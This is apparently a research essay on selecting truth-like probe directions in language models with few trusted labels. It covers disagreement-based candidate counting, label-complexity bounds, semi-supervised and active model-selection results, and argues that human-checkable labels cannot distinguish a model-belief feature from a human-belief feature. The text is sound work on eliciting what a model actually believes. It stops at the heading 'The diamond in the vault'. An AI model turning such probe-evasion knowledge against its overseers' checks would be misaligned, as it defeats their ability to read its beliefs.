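A model's width does not by itself keep the first kind of count small. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) that about k² log m neurons are enough to store m features that linear probes can read, if at most k are active at once. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This result probably has little bearing on truth-like features, because each assigns an answer to every question, so they would all be active at once.

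The count of eight is the relevant one for the two-stage procedure, because the search can return any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model itself ever computes that combination. So even if Burns is right that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, the search could still return many more directions. The eight directions are also distinct candidates, because each gives a different set of answers, whereas Roger's million sums may all give nearly the same set.

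### Counting by answers

It is better to compare candidates by their disagreement rate, the share of questions in a given set on which they give different answers. Accuracy limits this rate, because two probes can disagree on a yes-or-no question only if exactly one of them is wrong. If each is 91% accurate, each is wrong on 9% of the questions, so their disagreement rate can range from 0%, if they make all the same mistakes, to 18%, if they have no mistakes in common. If their mistakes are independent, the rate is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 16%. The probes from Roger's first two rounds, which were 92% and 91% accurate, could have disagreed on anywhere from 1% to 17% of the questions.

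These limits apply only to the questions used to measure accuracy. The same two probes could disagree on any harder question. A researcher who uses questions people have settled to decide which candidates to merge may therefore merge the model-belief and human-belief features. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so the researcher can compare the candidates on the hard questions instead.

The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether their probes give different answers. In an example from Roger, every true statement sits at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), so each coordinate is a perfect probe, and these probes give identical answers even though they are perpendicular. Probes with similar directions can also disagree. The directions (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, 0, 0.3) have a cosine similarity of 0.92. But if the first coordinate of the activations is always 0.1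 or −0.1, while the second and third are 1 or −1 and unrelated to each other, one probe follows the second coordinate and the other follows the third, so they disagree on half the questions.

A researcher could group the candidates as follows.

1. Collect a few thousand unlabelled questions of the kind that need answers, including hard ones, and keep them out of the search. Record every candidate's answers.
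2. Compute the disagreement rate D for each pair. If it is above 50%, reverse one candidate and use 100% − D, because a probe and its opposite are one candidate with an unknown sign.
3. Repeat the search for a few candidates on different halves of the training questions, and measure how often each copy disagrees with its original. The threshold for merging should be a little above this rate.
4. Merge the closest candidates first, and stop when any further merger would put two candidates that disagree more than the threshold into one group.
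5. Recalculate the rates separately for each topic and type of question, and split any group whose members clearly disagree on one of them.
6. From each group, keep the member that disagrees least with the others.

Suppose directions A and B disagree on 3% of the questions, A and C on 98%, and B and C on 96%. Reversing C changes the last two figures to 2% and 4%, so with a threshold of 5% all three count as one candidate. If a fourth direction, D, disagrees with each of them on about 14% of the questions, even after any needed reversal, the four directions amount to two candidates.

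The fourth step compares every pair because small differences add up. If A and B disagree on 4% of questions and B and C disagree on another 4%, A and C may disagree on 8%. The fifth step is needed because two candidates can differ on one kind of question and still have a low overall disagreement rate. In the experiment with Alice, the rival answers differed only for companies. If companies made up 5% of the questions, a probe that followed Alice's opinion and one that followed the truth would disagree on at most 5% of all questions, and a threshold of 5% would merge them.

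Sample size matters for the same reason. If two candidates differ on one question in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 questions will show no disagreement about 37% of the time. It therefore seems better to set the threshold low and keep a few near-copies, because the number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, while a wrong merger can remove the right answers without anyone noticing.

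### Directions that change with layer, task and prompt

So far, the candidates have come from one layer and one style of prompt. Other layers and prompts usually give other directions. Some of these are new candidates, but others are the same candidate found at a different layer or with a different prompt, or only part of a candidate.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained supervised probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks ranged from judging statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" to counting cities and checking sums with three operations. One early-layer probe is clearly a different candidate from truth. In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked the true ones above the false ones almost perfectly, but it ranked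 nearly every false negated statement above the true negated ones. On a set of half plain and half negated statements, it would disagree with a true-or-false probe on about half the questions. On a set without negations, the two would give nearly identical answers.

The effect was different when the researchers changed the prompt, either showing the model a bare statement or first asking whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, negations and pairs of facts joined by "and", the probes from the two prompts were almost perpendicular. But probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly with either prompt, at least in the later layers, so good probes from the two prompts must give nearly the same answers. They are one candidate, though a researcher may have to use each probe with its own prompt. When the researchers only reworded the instruction to judge correctness,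 the probes were closely aligned.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured this effect for another concept, whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Noël built directions in ten open models from 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text. Directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same wordings but different halves of the tasks, and 0.37 when they came from different wordings. Truth directions may behave differently, although researchers often build them in the same way. If they behave similarly, the agreement between Roger's restarts shows only that CCS is stable for a fixed prompt and dataset.

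The accuracy of CCS can also depend on the layer and the position in the text where activations are read. When Roger added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS's accuracy fell sharply on GPT-J's last layer, although a supervised probe still did well there. CCS did better eight layers earlier. On UnifiedQA, the added phrase didn't affect CCS's accuracy at either depth.

Some directions work for one kind of question and fail on another. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five. The score is the chance of ranking a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the information was present in a different direction. The two-city probe is therefore only part of a candidate, and a complete candidate would need another direction for the five-city questions. The two-city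 probe doesn't count as a rival on those questions, because it ranks their statements only slightly better than chance.

More capable models may have fewer fragments. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-trained version. Better than chance is a low bar, and the choice of layer may explain part of the pattern. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at about layer 12, where, according to Poulis and colleagues, the model is still separating truth from the presence of a negation. Fragments also may not always be a problem, since Roger found that one CCS probe trained on all his datasets did about as well as a separate probe for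 each.

Where there are fragments, the example with three facts becomes realistic. If a model has separate directions for recalled facts, counting and arithmetic, and the search leaves the sign of each open, there are eight ways to combine them. Every combination is coherent on each contrast pair, and each gives different answers. (Whether the model uses these directions when it answers is a separate question, which takes experiments on its activations.)

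A researcher can rule out some combinations by testing a fragment on neighbouring tasks. In the Llama model, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts and their negations and conjunctions, and 1.0 when the prompt asked about correctness. Knowing the sign for arithmetic therefore gives the sign for those facts. The 0.57 on five-city counting is too close to guessing to determine a sign, so the sign for such questions would have to come from a trusted label on the counting task itself.

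## How many trusted labels the choice takes

Choosing one of eight candidates takes three bits of information, which can require anywhere from three trusted labels to several thousand. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, and it supplies a full bit only if the remaining candidates split evenly on the question. If seven candidates answer "Yes", one answers "No", and all eight are equally likely to be right, the label supplies about 0.54 bits on average. If all eight agree, it supplies none. So when two candidates disagree on 5% of questions, a researcher who labels random questions needs 20 labels on average to reach one that decides between them.

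### When one candidate is always right

The simplest case assumes that one of the k candidates is right about every question, that every label is correct, and that the researcher labels questions picked at random. Suppose each wrong candidate differs from the right one on at least a share d of the questions. A wrong candidate then matches one label with probability at most 1 − d, and matches m labels in a row with probability at most (1 − d)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−dm). The chance that at least one wrong candidate survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is below k·e^(−dm). To keep it below a chosen risk δ, the researcher needs this many labels:

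m = ln(k/δ) / d

With d = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 102 labels for 8 candidates and 338 for 2²⁰, the million or so combinations that Roger counted. The table gives the number for other values of d at the same 5% risk.

| Candidates | d = 20% | d = 5% | d = 1% | d = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 74 | 369 | 3,689 |
| 8 | 26 | 102 | 508 | 5,076 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 199 | 993 | 9,928 |
| 2²⁰ | 85 | 338 | 1,686 | 16,859 |

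The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the search leaves 20 bits open (about a million candidates), as Roger argued, rather than 3 bits (eight candidates), as Burns imagined, the choice takes little more than three times as many labels. How often the candidates disagree matters much more, because cutting the disagreement rate to a fifth multiplies the labels by five.

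If d is 0, a rival matches every label, so no number of labels is enough. Here d is the rate of disagreement on questions the researcher can label. Two candidates may differ on a fifth of the hard questions, but if they agree on every question the researcher can label, d is 0.

Determining the sign takes very few labels. One label eliminates the reverse of the right candidate, because that reverse is wrong about everything. If a candidate is wrong on 5% of questions, its reverse is right on only those questions, so it has a 5% chance of matching one label.

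In practice nobody knows d in advance. Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the same argument to prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on d. It uses an error limit ε instead and needs nearly the same number of labels. Every candidate that matches all the labels is then probably wrong on at most a share ε of the questions. So after 102 labels, a researcher with eight candidates may still have two left, but can be fairly confident that neither is wrong on more than 5% of questions like the labelled ones.

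They also analyse a version of the merging step. The procedure keeps the candidate that best fits the unlabelled data, deletes every other candidate that disagrees with it on less than 3ε of the questions, and repeats this with the rest. The number of labels needed then depends on how many candidates were kept, which can be very few even if the original list was enormous, but the guarantee on the final error loosens to 6ε. To guarantee an error below 5%, the researcher would have to merge only candidates that disagree on less than 2.5% of questions.

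If the labels run out while several candidates survive, disagreement rates can still help choose among them. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, describes a method by Kääriäinen that picks the survivor whose largest disagreement with any other survivor is smallest. Suppose A and B disagree on 4% of questions, B and C on another 4%, and A and C on 8%. If one of the three is right, B is wrong on at most 4% of questions, whereas A or C could be wrong on 8%. The method can at best halve the worst-case error.

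### Labels on disagreement cases

Most random labels are wasted on questions where the candidates agree, so a researcher who can choose which questions to label can use far fewer. With eight candidates, binary search takes three labels. The best first question splits the candidates four against four, the next splits the remaining four evenly, and the third decides between the last two.

Such even splits may not exist. Suppose seven of the eight candidates are each wrong on a different topic, such as companies or medicine, and the eighth is right on all of them. Every disagreement case then separates one candidate from all the others, so the researcher needs seven labels to identify the eighth candidate, one to rule out each of the others. No list of eight needs more than seven, because each label on a disagreement case removes at least one candidate.

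A natural rule is to always label the question that divides the surviving candidates most evenly. Dasgupta (2004) proved in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that this rule needs approximately as few labels as any other strategy. It can still need many labels when no question divides the candidates evenly.

However, reducing the number of labels from 102 to between three and seven is safe only if one of the eight candidates is correct. Binary search always ends with one candidate, even if all eight are wrong, because each step keeps whichever side agrees with the label. Random labels would probably reveal the problem, since 102 of them have over a 95% chance of contradicting all eight candidates if each is wrong on at least 5% of questions.

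Balcan and Blum note that, with methods that need very few labels, a researcher who only hopes the right answer is on the list needs roughly another 1/ε labels to validate the winner, or 20 for an error limit of 5%. Twenty labels are a weak check, since a candidate that is wrong on 5% of questions would match 20 random labels 36% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 labels. A cautious researcher would therefore use three to seven labels to choose a candidate and about 60 to check it. The total is still below 102, but much closer to it than the number needed for the choice alone.

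### When no candidate is exactly right

Trusted labels record what is true, so even a feature that perfectly tracks the model's beliefs will contradict them wherever the model is mistaken. A probe may also read those beliefs imperfectly. Rejecting every candidate that contradicts a label would therefore be a serious error, because a candidate that is right on 95% of questions has only about a 0.5% chance of matching all the labels on 102 randomly chosen questions.

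The researcher has to compare accuracies instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, a candidate's measured accuracy on m random labels is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). For all k candidates to be within ε/2 of their true accuracy, with a total risk of δ, it is enough to have

m = (2/ε²) · ln(2k/δ)

labels. The candidate with the best measured accuracy is then within ε of the best on the list, because its own score may be too high by ε/2 and the best candidate's too low by ε/2. For eight candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 4,600 labels, 45 times as many as before. Halving ε now quadruples the number of labels instead of doubling it.

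This bound is loose because it treats each candidate's score separately, although all the candidates answer the same questions. Suppose one candidate is 91% accurate and another 86%, and they disagree on 10% of questions. The better candidate is then right on 75% of the disagreements. A majority of 24 labels on randomly chosen disagreements picks the better candidate with at least 95% probability. The formula above gives about 3,500 random labels for comparing two candidates, but 240 random questions would contain about 24 disagreements.

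The same example shows why binary search becomes unsafe here. The better candidate is wrong on 9% of all questions but on 25% of the disagreement cases. If a single contradiction eliminated a candidate, the better one would remain after three labels on disagreement cases only 42% of the time.

### When some labels are wrong

Now suppose one candidate is always right, but each label has a probability r of being wrong, independently of the question and of the candidates' answers. The researcher keeps the candidate with the fewest contradictions. On a disagreement case, a correct label counts against the wrong candidate and an incorrect label counts against the right one. A standard calculation, the Chernoff bound, shows that a given wrong candidate does at least as well as the right one over m random labels with probability at most

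[1 − d(1 − 2√(r(1 − r)))]ᵐ.

Adding up the risks as before gives

m = ln(k/δ) / [d(1 − 2√(r(1 − r)))].

With no wrong labels, this formula reduces to the original. For eight candidates with d = 0.05, the number of labels needed rises from 102 to 127 if 1% of labels are wrong, 254 if 10% are, and 508 if 20% are. At r = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the formula has no finite answer.

Binary search also works despite such errors if the researcher labels several questions for each split. If 10% of labels are wrong and each of three splits uses one label, all three labels are correct only 73% of the time. If the researcher instead uses the majority label from five different questions that split the candidates in the same way, that majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, so 15 labels find the right candidate about 97% of the time.

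All of this assumes that the label errors are independent of the candidates' answers. If the labels follow human belief where human belief is wrong, they favour the human-belief feature, and adding more labels makes the wrong choice look more certain.

### Castelli and Cover's argument for a few labels

The idea of learning mostly from unlabelled data, with only a few labels, is much older than language models. It always depends on an assumption about how the data relate to the answers. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) concluded that, roughly speaking, unlabelled data cannot improve the guarantees on how many labels a learner needs unless this assumption is very strong.

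Castelli and Cover made such an assumption in 1995. In their setting, nature first picks one of two classes and then draws an example from that class's own distribution. The unlabelled data are a mixture of the two distributions, and there is only one way to separate this mixture into its parts. With unlimited unlabelled data, a learner can therefore work out both distributions exactly, but not which class each belongs to. After n labels, the remaining excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, shrinks roughly as

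(2√(q(1 − q)) · ∫√(f₁(x)f₂(x)) dx)ⁿ.

Here q is the share of examples in the first class, and f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the two distributions. The integral measures their overlap, from 0 if they are separate to 1 if they are identical. If the classes are equally common and their distributions are bell curves with centres four standard deviations apart, the quantity in brackets is about 0.14, so each further label cuts the excess error to about a seventh of its previous value.

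Sinha and Belkin's *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect* restates a version of the result with limited unlabelled data. One part of the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/u, where u is the number of unlabelled examples, and another shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. In this sense, labelled examples are exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones. For a language model, the labels in this setting would supply only the missing sign of a single candidate.

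*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) lists the three assumptions behind the original result: each part of the mixture corresponds to a class, the learner knows the mixture, and there are only two classes. The third assumption holds for yes-or-no questions. A researcher with many unlabelled questions might come close to knowing the mixture, although this is difficult when activations have thousands of dimensions.

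Only the first assumption clearly fails for truth in a language model. The activations may separate most clearly by a random word in the prompt, by Alice's opinion, or by whether a question is about maths or politics, as Farquhar and Canavan and their colleagues found. From a few labels, the researcher would then learn only which of two irrelevant groups contains slightly more true statements. Balcan and Blum object more generally that the assumption allows only one natural distinction in the data, whereas most real data allow several.

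Sinha and Belkin analysed the case where the assumption is slightly wrong. The excess error falls exponentially until it is about as large as the error in the assumed model. After that, it falls only in proportion to 1/√n, and only if the learner uses the extra labels to fit a new boundary. More unlabelled data do not restore the faster rate. By analogy, a few labels may be enough to identify the best candidate on a list, but using more labels to confirm the choice does not remove that candidate's errors.

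Dan and colleagues also considered more than two classes. With K equally common classes, the number of labels needed to match each cluster to its class grows as K log K. In the simplest case, the learner needs to see one label from every cluster, which takes about 22 random labels on average for eight clusters. A similar count applies to a truth feature split into fragments, since each fragment whose sign is unknown needs at least one label.

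### Balcan and Blum's compatible hypotheses

Balcan and Blum wanted a theory that allowed for several plausible distinctions in the same data. In their framework, the researcher states how a correct classifier should behave on unlabelled examples. A compatibility function scores how well a classifier matches this behaviour on each example, from 0 to 1, and one minus the average score is the classifier's unlabelled error rate. The researcher uses unlabelled data to narrow the possible classifiers to those with a low unlabelled error rate, and the number of labels needed then depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers left. CCS fits this framework well. Its loss on a contrast pair is at most 2, so half the average loss can serve as the unlabelled error rate.

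They conclude that unlabelled data help when the right classifier has a low unlabelled error rate, not too many others do, and there are enough unlabelled data to measure these rates well.

For truth in a language model, the first condition is plausible where the model represents truth along a direction. The second fails if consistency on contrast pairs is the only requirement, because Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy it too. Restricting the search to linear probes doesn't help much unless the third condition also holds. Balcan and Blum consider linear classifiers in n dimensions that should put both members of a pair on the same side. They note that for almost any labelling of n/2 pairs, some fully compatible classifier produces it. The same algebra applies to contrast pairs, whose members should fall on opposite sides. In a model with 4,096-dimensional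 activations, linear probes with almost no CCS loss can therefore produce practically any set of answers to 2,048 questions. With 2²⁰⁴⁸ candidates and d = 0.05, the first formula gives about 28,000 labels, far more than the 2,048 needed to label every question.

The proposal avoids this number by counting only the candidates that the search returns. This is valid if the researcher fixes the list before looking at the labels, but the theory no longer guarantees that the right candidate is on it.

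Another of their results applies when each example has two views, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links pointing to it, that are independent once the correct label is fixed. Any classifier that gives matching answers on the two views must then be close to the truth, to its opposite, to "always yes" or to "always no". With enough unlabelled data, a single label is enough to identify the one close to the truth. The two halves of a contrast pair are far from independent in this sense, because they contain the same question and any distraction in it, such as the word "Banana". A consistency check based on two separate sources of evidence about the same fact would probably rule out more rivals, but only if the sources did not share misconceptions.

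Balcan and Blum also give a reason to keep the unsupervised search and the labels in separate stages instead of adding their errors into one score. In their example, one classifier has an unlabelled error rate of 0 but is wrong on half of all questions. A second has an unlabelled error rate of 0.5 but is wrong on only 10% of questions. All the rest have an unlabelled error rate of 0.6, and there are so many of them that some match every available label by chance. The second classifier is the right choice. If the score is the labelled error plus λ times the unlabelled error, the second classifier beats the first only if λ is at most 0.8, and beats those that match every label only if λ is at least 1, so no value of λ does both. A researcher who first discards every classifier with an unlabelled error rate above 0.5, then compares the remaining two on the labels, will usually choose correctly.

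## What small labelled validation sets have achieved in practice

Machine-learning researchers have long faced a similar choice when they use a few labelled examples, set aside as a validation set, to pick one of several trained models. In published experiments, a few dozen labels were often enough to avoid a bad model but too few to rank several good ones.

### When the models are nearly equal

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) compared five such methods on SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits. With 1,000 training labels, the methods had error rates from 5.35% to 7.62%, compared with 12.83% for the same network trained on only the labelled images.

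The researchers got these figures by tuning each method on a validation set of about 7,000 labels, as is usual. Someone with only 1,000 training labels would not have one that large, so the researchers drew ten separate validation sets at each of several smaller sizes and measured how much the error estimates varied. With 1,000 validation labels they could tell some of the methods apart, but with 100 they could not.

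They also calculated that measuring one error rate to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labels. Comparing two methods on the same images can take fewer labels, so they repeated the test using the difference between each method's error and that of one fixed method. With small validation sets, the uncertainty was still larger than the differences between the methods.

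Two of the methods had error rates of 5.65% and 7.19%. Suppose that on 8% of images, one method is right and the other is wrong. A set of 100 labelled images would then contain about eight of these, and the better method would be right on only about 60% of them, so the worse method would often score higher.

Small validation sets can still help tune a single method. In experiments on four medical-image datasets, *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning with a limited number of labels improved accuracy on the test images too. This is compatible with the earlier result, since bad settings can lower accuracy by far more than the point or two that separates good methods.

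*DMT* (2020) gets more from each label by adding up the probabilities a model gives to the right answers instead of counting the right answers. It used 200 validation images, so a single image changes the accuracy by 0.5 points. Truth probes also output probabilities, but rescaling a probe changes its confidence without changing its answers, so a researcher would have to put the probes on a common scale before comparing them this way.

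### When the labels come from somewhere else

In domain generalization, a model learns from several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and has to recognise objects in a new one, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for selecting a model, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched the best specialised algorithms. They also argued that an algorithm published without a selection rule is incomplete.

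The rule matters because a model that does best on held-out data from the training domains may do badly on the new one. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) shows examples of this and suggests that misleading correlations in the validation set are a major cause. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model that detects grass will do well on held-out photographs of the same kind. Choosing with labels from the new domain avoids this problem, but it uses information the method is supposed to do without. DomainBed's developers therefore asked researchers to disclose when they had chosen that way.

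*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in WILDS, a benchmark of realistic changes between training and test data. On four of its classification tasks, including identifying tumours in tissue images and animals in camera-trap photographs, the model chosen using the benchmark's own validation set was more than one percentage point worse than the best available. With 100 labels chosen at random from the test data, the average gap on these tasks ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 points.

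### Scores that use no target labels

Unsupervised domain adaptation is closer to the search for truth features. The model learns from labelled data in one domain and unlabelled data in the target domain. Researchers have proposed many scores for choosing a model without target labels. Some are higher when predictions are confident, and others when predictions form tight clusters.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, checked how researchers had chosen their models. Most of the code they examined used the target labels to choose models, whatever method the accompanying paper described. They called this the oracle, and pointed out that the choice of score for selecting models might matter more than the differences between adaptation algorithms.

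*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), a later comparison by Musgrave and colleagues, tested ways to choose training runs without the oracle. On 12 transfers between types of image, a model with no adaptation averaged about 50% accuracy. One adaptation method, batch nuclear-norm maximization, averaged about 59% when the oracle chose among its training runs. The runs chosen with even the best scores tended to be worse than the oracle's choices, and in many cases they were less accurate than the model with no adaptation. So the search often produced a good model that the researchers could not identify without labels.

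Newer scores are better on average but still unreliable. Kay and colleagues compared several on ten image transfers of the same kind. Choosing the model with the most confident predictions gave a result between 0.3 and 9.1 points below the best model. Choosing by accuracy on the original domain, weighted towards examples that resemble the target, gave a result between 3.5 and 49.3 points below the best. With their own score, which measures how much each model agrees with the others, the gap was between 0.1 and 4.8 points.

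Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models*, rank every option on seven label-free scores and pick the one with the best average rank. Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSSL*, tested this rule on existing methods in 12 image-classification settings, where it lost between 1.7 and 42.7 points. A score that worked on one pool of models could also fail on another pool built for the same dataset. On an object-counting task, choosing by any of three clustering scores lost at most 3 points with one set of programs and 15 to 39 points with another.

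These results suggest that CCS loss, like any other measure of coherence, is a poor way to choose a truth-like feature. Such a measure can help produce the list of candidates, but a candidate's rank is weak evidence about whether it is the right one.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active model selection uses a limited number of labels on the examples that best separate a given pool of models. In an early version, *Active Model Selection* (Madani, 2012), each test scored one model on one random example. The task is easier when every model's answers are already recorded, as they would be for truth candidates, because each label can then be used to score every model.

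Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, give each model a probability of being the best. After each label, they multiply the probability by 1 − ε if the model was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose eight models start at 12.5% each, ε is 0.1, and four of them get the first label right. Those four rise to 22.5% each, and the others fall to 2.5%. A model's probability never reaches zero, so the best model can recover from a wrong label or a mistake of its own. They next label the example they expect to leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.

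The method of Kay and colleagues, called CODA, also uses agreement among the models:

1. Add up all the models' predictions on each example and take the most popular answer as a provisional label.
2. Compare each model with the provisional labels to estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake.
3. Calculate each model's probability of being the best.
4. Get a real label for the example expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best model most, update the estimates, and repeat from step 3.

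They tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models. On over half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best, and on over 80% it needed fewer than 100. They write that earlier methods often needed several hundred to several thousand labels. On 18 of the tasks, CODA had a lower total loss over the first 100 labels than any of the five alternatives.

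However, CODA did very badly on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. After 50 labels its chosen model was 0.4 points below the best, but after 100 labels it was 56 points below. CODA had wrongly estimated that the two answers were about equally common, and at around the 70th label it switched to a model that gave the same answer to every question. The model chosen using 100 random labels was 2.9 points below the best. The label-free check for one-sided candidates would have prevented this failure.

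*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) extends active selection to language models. The method is to label the question on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers. For yes-or-no questions, this is the question with the smallest p² + (1 − p)², where p is the total probability of the candidates answering "Yes". With eight equally likely candidates, the sum is 0.5 for a split of four against four and 0.78 for seven against one, so the rule favours even splits, like the rule that Dasgupta analysed.

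Across 23 datasets and 156 models, one method found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. It was less reliable if stopped early. On a set of school maths problems, with enough labels for the method to pick the best model in 70% of runs, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model in the worst 5% of runs, compared with 2.4% for random labelling with the same number of labels.

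*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) studied how to choose which questions to label when they arrive one at a time and the researcher must decide on each one immediately. Its method saved up to 71.67% of the labels across ten datasets. When the aim was only to get within 2.5% of the best model, though, the method saved no labels on three datasets and needed 20% and 28% more on two others.

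### Random labels against clever ones

Lin and colleagues provide the largest recent test. They had AI agents write programs that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In 8 of 12 settings, the agents' best program beat the best existing method, but only if someone used the test labels to identify it. Choosing by a small labelled validation split lost nothing in one setting and 47 points in another, which used images of diabetic eye disease. The worst loss from choosing by the agents' label-free score was 24 points.

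Real labels did worse than none, probably in part because the agents had used the validation score throughout their search, so the winning program may have scored well because of quirks in those few images. The researchers then collected 16,977 programs, both the agents' and existing ones, and tested several methods of choosing among them with at most 25 new labels from the test images. All of these methods had much smaller losses than the label-free scores. Labelling images at random did very well, and it had the smallest average loss on the pools of existing programs.

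Many of these programs differed by tens of points, so 25 labels could be enough here, whereas 100 were too few for Oliver and colleagues. More labels did not always help the active methods. On one set of eye-disease programs, both CODA and the method of Okanovic and colleagues found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels they switched to one that was 30% less accurate.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether to use all the labels for training and choose with a label-free score, or to train on half and choose with the other half. Splitting the labels gained 19 to 26 points on the eye-disease images, where the label-free score was poor, but lost between 1 and 29 points on four of the other five datasets. An unsupervised search for truth needs no labels for training, so all of them can be used for choosing.

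Which labels are useful also depends on what the researcher wants from the chosen candidate. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons among classifiers on nine datasets. Labelling every example on which at least two classifiers disagreed, about 21% of the total, was always enough to identify the most accurate classifier, but never enough to identify the one with the best confidence ranking, meaning the fewest errors among its most confident answers. Two classifiers can give identical answers but differ in confidence ranking if one is most confident where it is right and the other where it is wrong. To identify the best ranking with certainty, Kuboyama needed labels on a further 41 to 42% of the examples, on which all the classifiers agreed. A researcher who wants a truth probe to abstain when it is unsure should therefore also label examples on which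 the candidates agree.

### Counting the labels used for tuning

Reported label counts often leave out the labels used for tuning. Researchers usually describe the SVHN experiments as using 1,000 labels, but the method also needed about 7,000 for validation, for a total of about 8,000. For CIFAR-10, another image dataset, studies commonly used 4,000 labels for training and 5,000 for validation. Describing a truth probe as "unsupervised" also leaves out labels if researchers used correct answers to choose its layer or sign.

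A fair count of labels includes every labelled question that influenced any decision, including the choice of layer, prompt, settings, stopping point, sign and final candidate. If a researcher uses 500 labelled questions to pick one of 32 layers and one of five prompts, then 30 more to choose among eight candidates, the procedure has used 530 labels.

Leaving the earlier choices of layer and prompt open may require fewer labels overall. If each combination of layer and prompt gives eight candidates, there are 1,280 candidates, or 2,560 counting both signs. If one candidate is always right and each rival is wrong on at least 5% of questions, choosing among all 2,560 requires labels for 217 randomly chosen questions, compared with 102 for choosing among eight.

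The label count should also include fresh labels for testing the chosen probe, because picking the highest scorer tends to overstate its accuracy. If 50 probes all guess independently on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will typically score about 61%.

Settings carried over from other tasks should be counted separately. Kay and colleagues fixed CODA's settings after a few initial experiments and did not adjust them for each dataset, which requires no new labels but assumes that the tasks are alike. Durmazkeser and colleagues needed no labels at all to tune their method because they used agreement among the models in place of correct answers. This assumes that the majority is usually right.

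### Applying these results to truth features

That assumption is riskier for truth features than for ordinary classifiers. If six of eight candidates follow human belief and two follow the model's own belief, CODA starts by treating human belief as correct wherever the two differ. By default, each real label changes its estimates only a hundredth as much as a standard Bayesian update would, so it could take many labels to overturn the majority. A researcher choosing among truth features should probably start with equal probabilities and count a group of near-copies as one candidate.

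The successes with 25 or 100 labels also depended on having labels for the target examples themselves. People could supply these by looking at an image or checking a reference answer, and Durmazkeser and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable source of labels. When people can't answer the target questions, researchers have to use labels from easier ones, which is like using labelled photographs to choose a model for sketches.

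The experiments could not have revealed a preference for human belief either, because the researchers measured each loss against answers that people had supplied or accepted.

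## Why labels people can check leave the main rival standing

Labels that people supply or accept can eliminate a candidate feature that follows answer length or political leaning, but however many a researcher collects, they can't favour the model-belief feature over the human-belief feature.

### The equal-score argument

Let m(q) be the model-belief feature's answer to a question q, h(q) the human-belief feature's answer, and y(q) the label. A candidate's score, such as its accuracy, depends on how its answers compare with the labels.

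Suppose people label every question correctly and the model also knows these answers. Then m(q) = h(q) = y(q) for every labelled question. The two candidates give the same answers to these questions, so any score computed from the answers and labels is the same for both.

Suppose m and h differ on some of the labelled questions. A sincere labeller writes down what people believe, so y(q) = h(q) on these questions too. Say there are 1,000 labels, and m and h differ on only ten of the questions, where the labellers share a misconception that the model lacks. The human-belief feature matches all 1,000 labels and the model-belief feature matches 990. If the researcher assumes that 5% of labels are wrong at random, each of the ten labels favours the human-belief feature by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, and together they favour it by about six trillion to one. Labels also favour the human-belief feature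 where people are right and the model is wrong.

Scores based on probabilities can separate two features that give the same answers, but the better score goes to whichever feature is more confident on questions both get right, and that could be either one.

### The diamond in the vault

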